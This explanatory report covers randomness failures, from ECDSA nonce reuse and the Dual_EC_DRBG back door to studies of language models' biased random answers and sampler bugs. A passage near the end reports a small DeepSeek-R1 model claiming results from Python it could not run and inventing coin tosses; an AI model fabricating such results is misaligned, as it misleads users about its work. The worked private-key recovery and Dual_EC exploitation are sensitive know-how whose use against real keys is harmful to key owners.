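Everything on the right is public. Once k is known, the first signature gives the private key:

d = (s₁k − z₁) / r

In a small example with n = 101, two messages with hashes 30 and 52 have the signatures (7, 75) and (7, 55). Then k = −22/20 modulo 101. Since 20 × 96 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, k = −22 × 96 = −2,112, which is 9 modulo 101. The private key is (75 × 9 − 30)/7 = 645/7, which is 20 modulo 101. With real keys the numbers have dozens of digits, but a computer still does the calculation in a tiny fraction of a second.

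Sony designed the PlayStation 3 to run only software with Sony's signature. Each signature should have used a new random number, called k, but in December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had used the same k every time. Two signed files were therefore enough to calculate the private key, and anyone who had it could sign software that the consoles would accept as Sony's own.

In August 2013, thieves stole bitcoin from wallets on Android phones, whose random number function could produce the same nonce twice. Bitcoin signatures are public, so the thieves only had to search the blockchain for repeated values of r.

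A nonce must also be unpredictable, because anyone who guesses k for a single signature can use the last formula to compute d. Debian therefore told users to abandon every DSA key that had signed anything on an affected machine, even keys made safely elsewhere (DSA is an older method with the same equations). An attacker with many signatures can sometimes recover the key from partial knowledge of k, using lattice methods like the one that recovered the NIST curve seeds. Breitner reports in *Nonce sense paper online* that a study with Nadia Heninger exposed about 300 Bitcoin keys, which held only about $54 in total. Many programs now avoid the problem by computing k from a hash of the private key and the message, so different messages get different nonces and signing needs no random numbers.

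### Generators with a planted weakness

Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST standardised in 2006, made random numbers with two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Its state is a number s. For each output, it

1. computes a new state s′, the first coordinate of sP;
2. computes the point R = s′Q and outputs its first coordinate without the top 16 bits.

It is easy to multiply a point by a number but infeasible, as far as anyone knows, to work backwards from the result to the number. An ordinary observer who sees the output therefore cannot find s′. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which

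P = eQ

The missing 16 bits have 65,536 possible values. For each one, this person can use the equation of the curve to find a candidate for R, and then multiply it by e. For the right candidate,

eR = e(s′Q) = s′(eQ) = s′P

and the first coordinate of s′P is the generator's next state. A little more output shows which candidate was right, and every later output follows. To everyone else, the numbers look random apart from a slight bias.

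Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew e, and nobody outside the National Security Agency has shown it since. The case against the agency rests on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Drawing on them, the *New York Times* reported in 2013 that the agency had put a back door in the standard. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in its software. Someone else can also take over a back door of this kind. In 2012, intruders replaced Q in the code of Juniper Networks' firewalls, so that anyone who knew the matching e could decrypt private traffic. Juniper found the change three years later.

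Eddie Tipton, who worked in information security at the US Multi-State Lottery Association, committed the Hot Lotto fraud through software he wrote for the machines that drew winning numbers. The machines normally took their seed from a Geiger counter. Tipton added code that used a seed he could predict, but it ran only on three dates a year, when the draw fell on a Wednesday or Saturday evening. He could then narrow the result to a few hundred combinations, compared with 10.9 million in an honest Hot Lotto draw. A test on any other date would have found nothing wrong because the added code did not run.

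One of those draws, on 29 December 2010, had a jackpot of $16.5 million. Tipton bought the winning ticket, but lottery staff were not allowed to play, and officials refused to pay the lawyers who claimed the prize for an unnamed client. In 2014, investigators released a shop's video of the purchase, and people who knew Tipton recognised him. He pleaded guilty in 2017, after investigators recovered the code from an old machine in Wisconsin.

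### Why the faults lasted for years

In all these cases the software kept running without an error, and its output looked normal to users. Debian's fault lasted 20 months, COLDCARD's more than five years and Libbitcoin's more than six. The last two were discovered only because owners noticed their coins were missing.

COLDCARD had checks on its random numbers. One rejected a number identical to the previous one, and another rejected a key seed with fewer than five different byte values. MicroPython's simple generator easily passes both. Coinkite's reviewers had confirmed that the finished firmware contained the hardware generator's code, but had not checked that the key-making code used it.

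Goldberg and Wagner concluded from the Netscape case that only outside experts who can read the source code will catch such mistakes. Their work and the poker case support outside scrutiny, since researchers reported both flaws before any known theft. But the source code of Debian's OpenSSL, Libbitcoin and COLDCARD was public the whole time. Coinkite also had one of the best AI models review its code a few weeks before the thefts, and the model missed the bug. After the thefts showed that something was wrong, several developers immediately reproduced the attack with help from AI models, according to the technical newsletter Bitcoin Optech (2026). Coinkite assumes that the thieves also used AI to find the bug, but has published no evidence of it. Its corrected software compiles only if rng_get leads to the hardware generator.

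## Where does the randomness in a language model's answer come from?

A chatbot that picks a number without using other software produces it the same way as the rest of its text. A neural network calculates probabilities, and an ordinary pseudo-random generator outside the network draws from them. The programs behind the weak wallets and rigged card games instead called a generator directly when they needed a random number.

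### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can use, often has more than 100,000 entries. To continue a text, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ/T)

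Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the operator chooses. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a low one favours the leading token. With only three tokens, the formula gives:

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| B | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

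Many systems then remove unlikely tokens, which would otherwise occasionally put a nonsense word into the text. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At T = 1, both k = 2 and p = 0.9 would remove C and leave A with 73% and B with 27%.

The sampler, an ordinary program outside the network, draws the next token. In the simplest method, it takes a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and returns A if the number is below 0.665, B if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and C otherwise. Some open-source samplers generate this number with the Mersenne Twister. The chosen token is then added to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

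Most modern systems use a method that runs faster on graphics processors, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR*. For each token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1, computes the noise −ln(−ln u), multiplies it by the temperature T and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. This gives exactly the softmax probabilities, but it needs a separate pseudo-random value for each token. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on checking such calculations, treats this as a significant burden.

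A working sampler reproduces any bias in the probabilities it receives from the network. If the network gives the number 7 a probability of 90%, the sampler returns 7 in about 90% of answers, and replacing its random number generator with a quantum device would not change that rate. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated these probabilities directly for 18 families of open models and checked the method by drawing 5,000 answers from one small model. Among the valid answers, the calculated probability of 15 was 57.9%, and the sampler returned it 58.7% of the time, so the bias was already present in the probabilities before sampling.

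### A fair number, digit by digit

A model that writes numbers one digit at a time needs quite uneven probabilities to produce an even draw from 1 to 100. Twelve of the numbers begin with 1 (1 itself, 10 to 19, and 100), and eleven begin with each other digit. The network must therefore produce these probabilities:

| Written so far | Stop | Write 0 | Write another digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 12/100 for 1; 11/100 for each of 2 to 9 |
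| 1 | 1/12 | 2/12 | 1/12 each |
| any of 2 to 9 | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 each |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| any other number | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After a 1, the digit 0 needs twice the probability of any other digit because it leads to both 10 and 100. The probability of a whole number is the product of the probabilities at each step, including the final stop. For 17 it is 12/100 × 1/12 × 1 = 1/100, and for 100 it is 12/100 × 2/12 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/100. Small errors in the stopping probability matter a lot. A network that chose the first digit with the correct probabilities but then stopped half the time would return a single-digit number in 50% of answers instead of 9%.

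Even a perfect network would give fair numbers only at T = 1, because temperature acts on every step separately. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared and rescaled, so 10 and 100 would each come up 1.85% of the time, nearly twice as often as they should.

Other models have a single token for each of these numbers, so the network has to give 100 tokens equal probability in one step. Truncation can then distort the draw more. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) lists the recommended settings for Qwen3, a family of open models, as T = 0.6, p = 0.95 and k = 20. With k = 20, a model that had one token per number could return at most 20 of the 100 numbers, even if its network gave them all equal probability. A model that writes single digits would avoid this limit, since it never has more than 11 valid options at a time. In practice, truncation explains little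 of the bias. For numbers from 1 to 30, Ansari found that top-p at 0.95 typically added only 0.035 to the total variation distance from an even draw.

A choice can also take several tokens to write. Gu and colleagues point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the model chooses between them at the second one.

### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the sampler draws every token of that reasoning too. If the reasoning ends with a decision to go with 42, the network will then give 42 a probability close to 1. The effective draw took place earlier, when the text first settled on that number. The overall probability of an answer n is a sum over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

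P(n) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(n | r)

This total could be fair even if each text led to only one number, as long as the texts leading to each number had the same combined probability. But the network would have to balance its probabilities across an enormous number of possible texts. Gu and colleagues mostly counted final answers because the probabilities just before the answer would reflect a choice already made in the reasoning.

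Reasoning does add some variety. When Gu and colleagues switched it off, Qwen3 returned 42 every time they asked for a number from 1 to 100. But adding more steps does not help if one of them requires a random number. Suppose a user wants A 70% of the time and tells the model to think of a number from 1 to 100, then answer A if it is 70 or lower. A model that nearly always thinks of 42 will nearly always answer A. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that such step-by-step schemes fail because they depend on the same biased draw. (Instruction-tuned models, which include most chatbots, have had further training to follow requests.)

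### Why a higher temperature rarely helps

Raising the temperature seems an obvious remedy, since it evens out the probabilities. How much it helps depends on the gap between the logits. For two tokens A and B,

p(A) / p(B) = e^((ℓ_A − ℓ_B)/T)

Jang and colleagues measured these gaps in GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, after asking it to choose at random with stated probabilities. The gap between the top two options ranged from 3.75 to over 16. With a gap of 14 and T = 1, A is 1.2 million times as likely as B. A 70/30 split needs a ratio of 7/3, so

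T = 14 / ln(7/3) = 14 / 0.847 ≈ 16.5

The highest temperature OpenAI's interface allows is 2, and at that setting B would still come up only about once in 1,100 answers. Even with the smallest gap, 3.75, producing this split would take a temperature of 4.4.

Removing the limit would create another problem, because a higher temperature also makes every irrelevant token more likely. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit 30 below A's. At T = 1, their combined probability is negligible. At T = 16.5, each has about 16% of A's probability, so A or B would appear only about once in 11,000 attempts. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 on models they could run themselves. The results still failed statistical tests for the requested distribution, and the models often didn't put their answer in the required format.

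Restricting sampling to A and B would exclude unwanted tokens, but the user would still have to measure the gap between the two logits and set the temperature for each prompt. Adjusting the temperature works better when the gap is small and the user wants equal chances, though even then it may not be enough. With a logit gap of 1 between heads and tails, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the split from 73/27 to 62/38.

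### Networks that receive a random seed

A network with no random input gives the same logits for the same text, apart from small rounding differences. Like any other deterministic program, it cannot add entropy, so any randomness it uses must come from its input, either in the user's text or in tokens that the sampler drew earlier. Gu and colleagues found that leading models can convert random numbers in the prompt into draws from simple distributions, so what they lack is a source of those numbers.

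Von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, gave small transformers a random seed as an extra input and studied when they would learn to use it. In one task, the network had to memorise a list of items too long for its memory and then recall one of them. Suppose it has room for 10 items out of 20. A network that always stores the first 10 items can answer half of all randomly chosen questions, and so can one that stores a random 10 each time, so randomness doesn't help on average. But if an opponent who knows which items the first network stores always asks for the twentieth, that network always fails, while the second still succeeds half the time.

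Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it gives a network no reason to use the seed. Von Oswald and colleagues instead minimised

(average of Lᵢ^q)^(1/q)

where Lᵢ is the error on input i, averaged over several seeds. With q = 1, this is the ordinary average. With a large q, the worst inputs dominate. For example, a network with errors of 0 and 1 on two inputs and a network with an error of 0.5 on both score the same at q = 1. At q = 100, the first scores 0.99 and the second still scores 0.5.

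In the recall task, the networks trained with q = 1 gave the same answer whatever the seed. Their answers began to vary with the seed at around q = 16. At q = 100, taking a majority vote over runs with many seeds gave nearly perfect recall on every input, because the runs that had stored the right item agreed with one another. The same approach worked for colouring the points of a ring so that no two neighbours had the same colour, and for searching a small grid for treasure.

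These networks were small and specially trained, and the method takes more computation as the number of seeds per example grows. The experiments show that a transformer can learn to use randomness from outside, but they give no reason to expect the same of a chatbot with ordinary training and no seed.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the token with the highest logit instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, but on most commercial services it does not.

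Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order of additions can matter. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that answers vary mainly because servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. A common earlier explanation was that the many parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. The calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical change can reverse their ranking and change the rest of the text.

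The company asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of the repeatable software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. That version also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable at higher temperatures too. Someone who wants 100 independent answers to the same prompt must therefore use a different seed each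 time.

The variation at temperature zero is a poor substitute for a random draw. The choice between "Queens" and "New York City" had only 0.012 bits of min-entropy, and even the full 1,000-token answers had about 3.7 bits, based on the most common one, which appeared 78 times. The odds depend on the server's load, which other users can influence, and nobody designed them to be even. When the gap between the top two numbers is several logits, rounding will almost never change the answer. Ansari compared the top answers of identical models on two machines and found the same number in 117 of 125 cases. The disagreements came from near-ties, where a rounding difference could change the top answer.

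### A sampler that dropped the likeliest token

The sampler can also fail, as it did on Anthropic's servers in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), some of its software calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, while other steps on the same Google chips used 32 bits. The steps could rank different tokens as most likely, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped from the candidates. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for dropped tokens at temperature zero. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate version of top-k. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but for some batch sizes it returned completely wrong results.

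If the network gives heads 60% and tails 40%, a fault like this can drop heads and make tails certain. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It was hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company switched to an exact top-k and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision.

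Karvonen and colleagues blame the missing tokens for the Thai and Chinese characters that appeared in some English answers at the time. Anthropic attributes the characters to a separate error, which gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare.

Karvonen and colleagues also propose a way to catch sampler faults. Someone who has the model and the sampler's seed can repeat each draw and compare the tokens. More than 98% match when the system works properly, and the few mismatches come from rounding. In tests on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the check detected a wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, within a few thousand tokens. It tests only whether a system follows its own specification, so a model whose probabilities always produce 42 when it is asked for a random number would pass.

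## How far are language models' answers from the distributions they are asked for?

In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked ChatGPT-4 and Codex, a programming model, for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. They collected 510 numbers from ChatGPT-4 and 200 from Codex, and neither set was close to even. They also distinguished independent calls, which request one value per fresh conversation, from batch generation, which requests many values in one response. Later studies still compare the two methods.

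In 2026, several groups ran larger tests on newer models. When they requested each value in a separate call, most models returned a few values over and over. When they requested values in batches, the values were often spread much more evenly but followed patterns.

### One value at a time

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for several kinds of random value, making 200 independent calls for each:

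| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 15 of 100 |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 4 of 10 |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 16 of 26 |
| Coin toss | heads | 85% | 2 of 2 |

These answers had about 0.4 bits of min-entropy, whereas a uniform draw from 1 to 100 has 6.6. When asked for a decimal between 0 and 1, GPT-4o gave only values from 0.27 to 0.76. Their standard deviation was 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a uniform distribution.

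When a prompt ruled out GPT-4o's most frequent answer, another number became the most frequent. In 200 calls with a prompt that ruled out 42, GPT-4o never gave that number, but it answered 37 in 52% of them. When the prompt ruled out 7, it answered 3 in 71% of calls.

GPT-4o also failed when the researchers stated the probabilities. Asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. They also asked it to answer 1 and 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4, and it answered 1 every time.

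GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Jang and colleagues repeated the test on five other models. The results for whole numbers from 1 to 100, again with 200 calls each, varied widely:

| Model | Favourite | Share of answers | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
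| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Fair draw, typical result | none | about 3% | about 87 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to a fair draw by a wide margin, but someone guessing its number would still be right 1 time in 9 instead of 1 in 100. It also came closer than GPT-4o when given probabilities. On the 70/30 task, it gave its most common answer 77% of the time, but on an even choice from 1 to 5, it gave one number 46% of the time instead of 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in every call on six of the seven tasks with stated probabilities, one of which was to always answer 5.

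Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind made 1,024 independent calls for each distribution to models from the Qwen3 and Gemini families. For an even choice among the digits 0 to 9, the largest p-value in their main comparison was about 10⁻²³⁵, from Qwen3-32B, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's was below 10⁻³⁰⁰. P-values this small rule out chance but do not directly measure the size of the bias. With 1,024 answers, a single digit coming up about 41% of the time, with the other nine sharing the rest equally, would give a p-value of about 10⁻²³⁵.

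Gu and colleagues also asked for numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Values near 0 should be the most common, but Qwen3-14B most often gave values about half a standard deviation above or below 0.

### Fifteen distributions and 448 problems

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested more kinds of distribution with more samples. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, for numbers from 15 named distributions with stated parameters. Each model generated 1,000 numbers per distribution by each method, at temperature 1 and without truncation.

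Zhao and colleagues used a chi-square test for distributions over whole numbers and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for the others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of the model's numbers that are no larger than x with the same share in a reference sample, at every value x. Its statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares. The researchers rejected a model's sample if the p-value was below 1%.

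When each answer came from an independent call, 10 of the 11 models failed on all 15 distributions. The eleventh passed only one, a choice between 1 and 0 in which 1 should come up 70% of the time. On that task, six of the other models scored about as badly as a model that always answered 1 would.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the average distance that the numbers would have to move to match the requested distribution. For an even spread between 0 and 1, every model was off by at least 0.15 when each number came from an independent call. A model that always answered 0.5 would be off by 0.25, and three of the 11 models did worse.

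A second large test gave less bleak results. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, wrote 448 problems, most of them with the help of GPT-5.4. Some name a distribution. Others describe a situation, such as an engineer inspecting six components with different chances of failure, or show a short program that uses random numbers and ask for a possible output. The researchers made 100 independent calls for each problem and compared the answers with 10,000 correct samples. An ordinary pseudo-random generator passed every time. The language models did much worse:

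| Model | Problems passed |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7% |

GPT-4o passed on nearly a quarter of these problems but, with independent calls, on none of Zhao and colleagues' distributions. The two studies used different problems, and Zhao and colleagues' test was also stricter. Abaskohi and colleagues had only 100 answers per problem and rejected a model only if the p-value was below 1 in 10,000, so a model could pass with a D of up to about 0.22. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 numbers and a 1% threshold, which lowers the limit to about 0.07. A model whose largest error was 0.15 would usually pass the first test and fail the second.

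The number of answers also made a large difference within the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 98% of the problems when judged on two answers, 34% with 20, and 5% with 100. A user who asks once or twice would therefore rarely notice anything wrong.

Turning on long reasoning raised the scores of three of the four models tested by 1 to 3.5 percentage points but did not change the score of the fourth, Qwen3.5 35B. That model's reasoning included many different numbers, but its final answer was usually the same number.

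Newer models are not consistently better. GPT-5.4 used far more of the numbers from 1 to 100 than GPT-4o did, but on this benchmark it scored lower than both GPT-4o and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. No published test appears to cover models released since mid-2026, so this evidence doesn't show whether the latest ones have improved.

### Many values in one response

Zhao and colleagues found that models did better in batch mode. The median model passed on one of the 15 distributions (7%), and the best, GPT-4o, passed on six (40%), including the three simplest. For an even spread between 0 and 1, the most accurate model was off by only 0.009 on average. Distributions in which extreme values are common were harder. According to the paper's discussion, no model passed on two of these, the Cauchy and chi-square distributions, but its results list one batch-mode pass for each.

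Batches and independent calls fail differently because of what the network receives as input. In independent calls, it gets the same text each time, so it gives every number the same probability each time. The sampler's draws are independent of one another, but they come from a lopsided distribution. Zhao and colleagues write the expected error after N calls as

error(N) = Δ + noise

where Δ is the fixed gap between the model's distribution and the requested one, and the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. More calls therefore measure the bias more precisely without reducing it. (Their experiments with two models showed the error rising slightly with more calls, which this formula does not explain.)

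In a batch, the network's input also includes the numbers it has already produced. If 7 has come up several times, the network can make 7 less likely and a missing number more likely. This evens out the counts but makes each number depend on the ones before it.

Suppose a model writes 125 numbers from 1 to 10 and never gives the same number twice in a row, but is otherwise fair. Each number still has a 10% share on average, so a chi-square test on the totals would not detect this. But a fair source would repeat the previous number about 12 times, and only about one in 470,000 fair sequences of this length would contain no immediate repeats.

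Gu and colleagues found similar patterns in digits from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they requested each digit in a separate call and listed all the earlier digits in the prompt, the totals were reasonably even, but the model tended to move away from the digit it had just given, an effect that lasted for up to ten digits. When the prompt included only the latest digit, the answers alternated between 7 and low digits, mainly 1 and 2. In a batch, the digits sometimes repeated every ten places, so the rest could be predicted from the first ten. The models also had trouble producing the requested 1,024 values.

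Singh tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on two ranges, 1 to 10 and 0 to 255, asking for numbers either in batches or one at a time. Each combination of model, range and method had eight runs of 125 numbers. The batches passed Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests for evenness but failed every test of independence, and none in the wider range passed NIST's suite of randomness tests. When asked for one number at a time, both models settled on 7 in the narrow range and 173 in the wide one. In the narrow range, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 7 every time. GPT-5.4 looks much worse in these results than in Jang and colleagues' test, where its most common answer had only an 11% share, so a good result with one range and prompt may not carry over to another.

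Jang and colleagues varied the length of the list to see when the improvement appears. They asked GPT-4o for 40 lists of each length and measured the total variation distance from the requested distribution:

| Task | 1 value | 2 values | 5 values | 20 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice from 1 to 5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 70/30 choice | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
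| Five options with unequal chances | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

A list of one value is no better than an independent call, because the model has no earlier values to balance. With two coin tosses per list, the distance falls to 0.00, which is suspiciously low because the share of heads in forty fair pairs would typically be off by about 0.04. Similarly, lists of five numbers from 1 to 5 match an even distribution exactly if each list contains every number once, but five fair draws would include every number less than 4% of the time.

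GPT-4o's ten lists of 20 values for each task were in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97, where 1 means identical order. Coin tosses mostly alternated between heads and tails. In the task with five unequal options, the model grouped equal values together in roughly the right proportions. Because the model wrote nearly the same list each time, asking for another would add very little randomness.

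Gu and colleagues found that, across repeated runs, the first and second values in a batch did not follow the requested distribution, and batches requested from a bell curve always began within a very small range. Someone who requests a batch and uses only its first number therefore loses the advantage of batching.

In 2023, Renda and colleagues found the opposite, that independent sampling was usually more accurate than writing numbers in sequence. They used early LLaMA models and included up to ten correct examples in the prompt, which helped considerably. The smaller models often got stuck in repetitive sequences. But the researchers suggested that a more powerful model might use sequences to make up for poor single draws, and the 2026 results fit that suggestion.

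When Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 for up to 2,000 values at a time, the errors fell at first as the batches got longer, then rose steadily beyond about 1,000 values.

### Order, format and language

The order of the options can matter more than their meaning. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose evenly from *left, right, up, down, fire*, and it favoured *up*, the middle option. When they changed the order to *up, down, left, right, fire*, it favoured *left*, now in the middle, and *right*, just after it.

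Shuffling a list was especially hard for some of the leading models. The lists in Abaskohi and colleagues' benchmark had at most five items, and the test checked only whether each item was equally likely to come first. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on every list, while DeepSeek V3.2 and three small models passed on 37% of them.

Language models are also biased when they generate random text. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which each model wrote five sets of 200 strings, each string made of 16 characters drawn from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard. Several models used a large part of this character set, but all used some characters far too often. The average D ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the model, while a fair source would rarely exceed 0.03 on a set of 200 strings.

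The language of the prompt also changes the results. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, wrote 100 text questions whose options were meant to be equally good, and told seven models to choose at random. They asked each question 50 times in English and in Chinese, with reasoning turned off. Their randomness index divides the entropy of the answers by its largest possible value, so an even split scores 1 and a model that always gives the same answer scores 0. The averages were:

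| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

For a choice between two options, an index of 0.78 corresponds to a split of about 77/23, and 0.18 to about 97/3. Kimi K2.5 was therefore moderately biased in English but gave nearly the same answer every time in Chinese. On a separate set of 100 questions with pictures, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse in English, scoring 0.07 compared with 0.47 in Chinese. Translation also changes the words for the options, so part of the difference may come from particular words rather than from the language as a whole.

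An earlier study, *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025), covered more languages but used older and mostly smaller models. Coronado-Blázquez made 75,600 independent calls to six models in Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, using three ranges (1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100) and six temperatures. The favourite numbers depended on the model and changed significantly with the language of the prompt.

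One of the six models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning, in English about 70% of the time. In about 60% of calls it described imaginary dice, coins or similar devices. In more than 60% it proposed running a Python function, which it could not do, and in many of those cases it reported a result anyway.

One of its schemes contained modulo bias. The model proposed seven coin tosses to make a number N from 0 to 127, then converted it as follows:

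- if N is 99 or less, answer N + 1;
- if N is 100 or more, answer N − 28.

The second rule produces only the numbers 72 to 99, which the first rule also produces, so those 28 numbers are twice as likely as the rest. The model had claimed that each outcome would map uniquely to a number from 1 to 100. It also made up the coin tosses, but the answers would have been biased even with real ones.

The biases differ enough between models to help identify a model. *FLIPS* (2026) proposes fingerprinting a model by asking it for random sequences and analysing them with NIST's test suite. But different models can also favour the same numbers. *An Experiment in Machine Randomness*, an anonymous and undated web page, describes asking about fifty models for a number from 1 to 10,000. The page reports 40 answers, and at least four of them were 4,729. With 40 fair draws, the chance of any repeat would be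 under 8%.

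## Why do language models favour the same few answers?

The bias could come from the human-written text that models first learn from, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, or the sampler's settings. The settings matter least, since truncation added little to the bias in Ansari's tests. Human habits explain some of the favourites, but most of the concentration on a few answers appears during the later training.

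### How people choose random numbers

In 1976, the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka reported asking 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. When they combined the answers with those from three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people had chosen 7, nearly three times the 10% expected by chance. Kubovy and Psotka argued that people deliberately look for an answer that will seem spontaneous. They suggested that 0 and 1 feel like endpoints, 5 feels like a midpoint, and even numbers and multiples of 3 seem too regular, which leaves only 7.

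The writer Ian Leslie describes their follow-up experiments. When the range was 6 to 15, only 17% chose 7. The share was about the same when the researcher asked for a number from 0 to 9 and casually added "like 7". When asked for a number in the twenties, 27.7% of people chose 27, but only 15.5% chose 77 when asked for one in the seventies, perhaps because it looked too obvious. These results count against the idea that people pick 7 only because it is a lucky number. But 17% is well above the 10% expected if people chose evenly, so culture may play some part. *A short note on number preference* argues for combining the two explanations.

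People are also predictable when they make a series of choices. In 1953, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine that guessed which of two options a player would choose next. According to his memo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine recorded whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched options in between, which gives eight possible situations. If the player had reacted the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted the same reaction again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

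Harford (2026), in *Random is as random does*, reports that Shannon's matching-pennies machine needed only 16 bits of memory and guessed correctly 65% of the time. A more complicated machine by his colleague David Hagelbarger was right 53% of the time. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both in software and played them against each other. Shannon's won by an average of 56 to 44 over ten games of 100 rounds.

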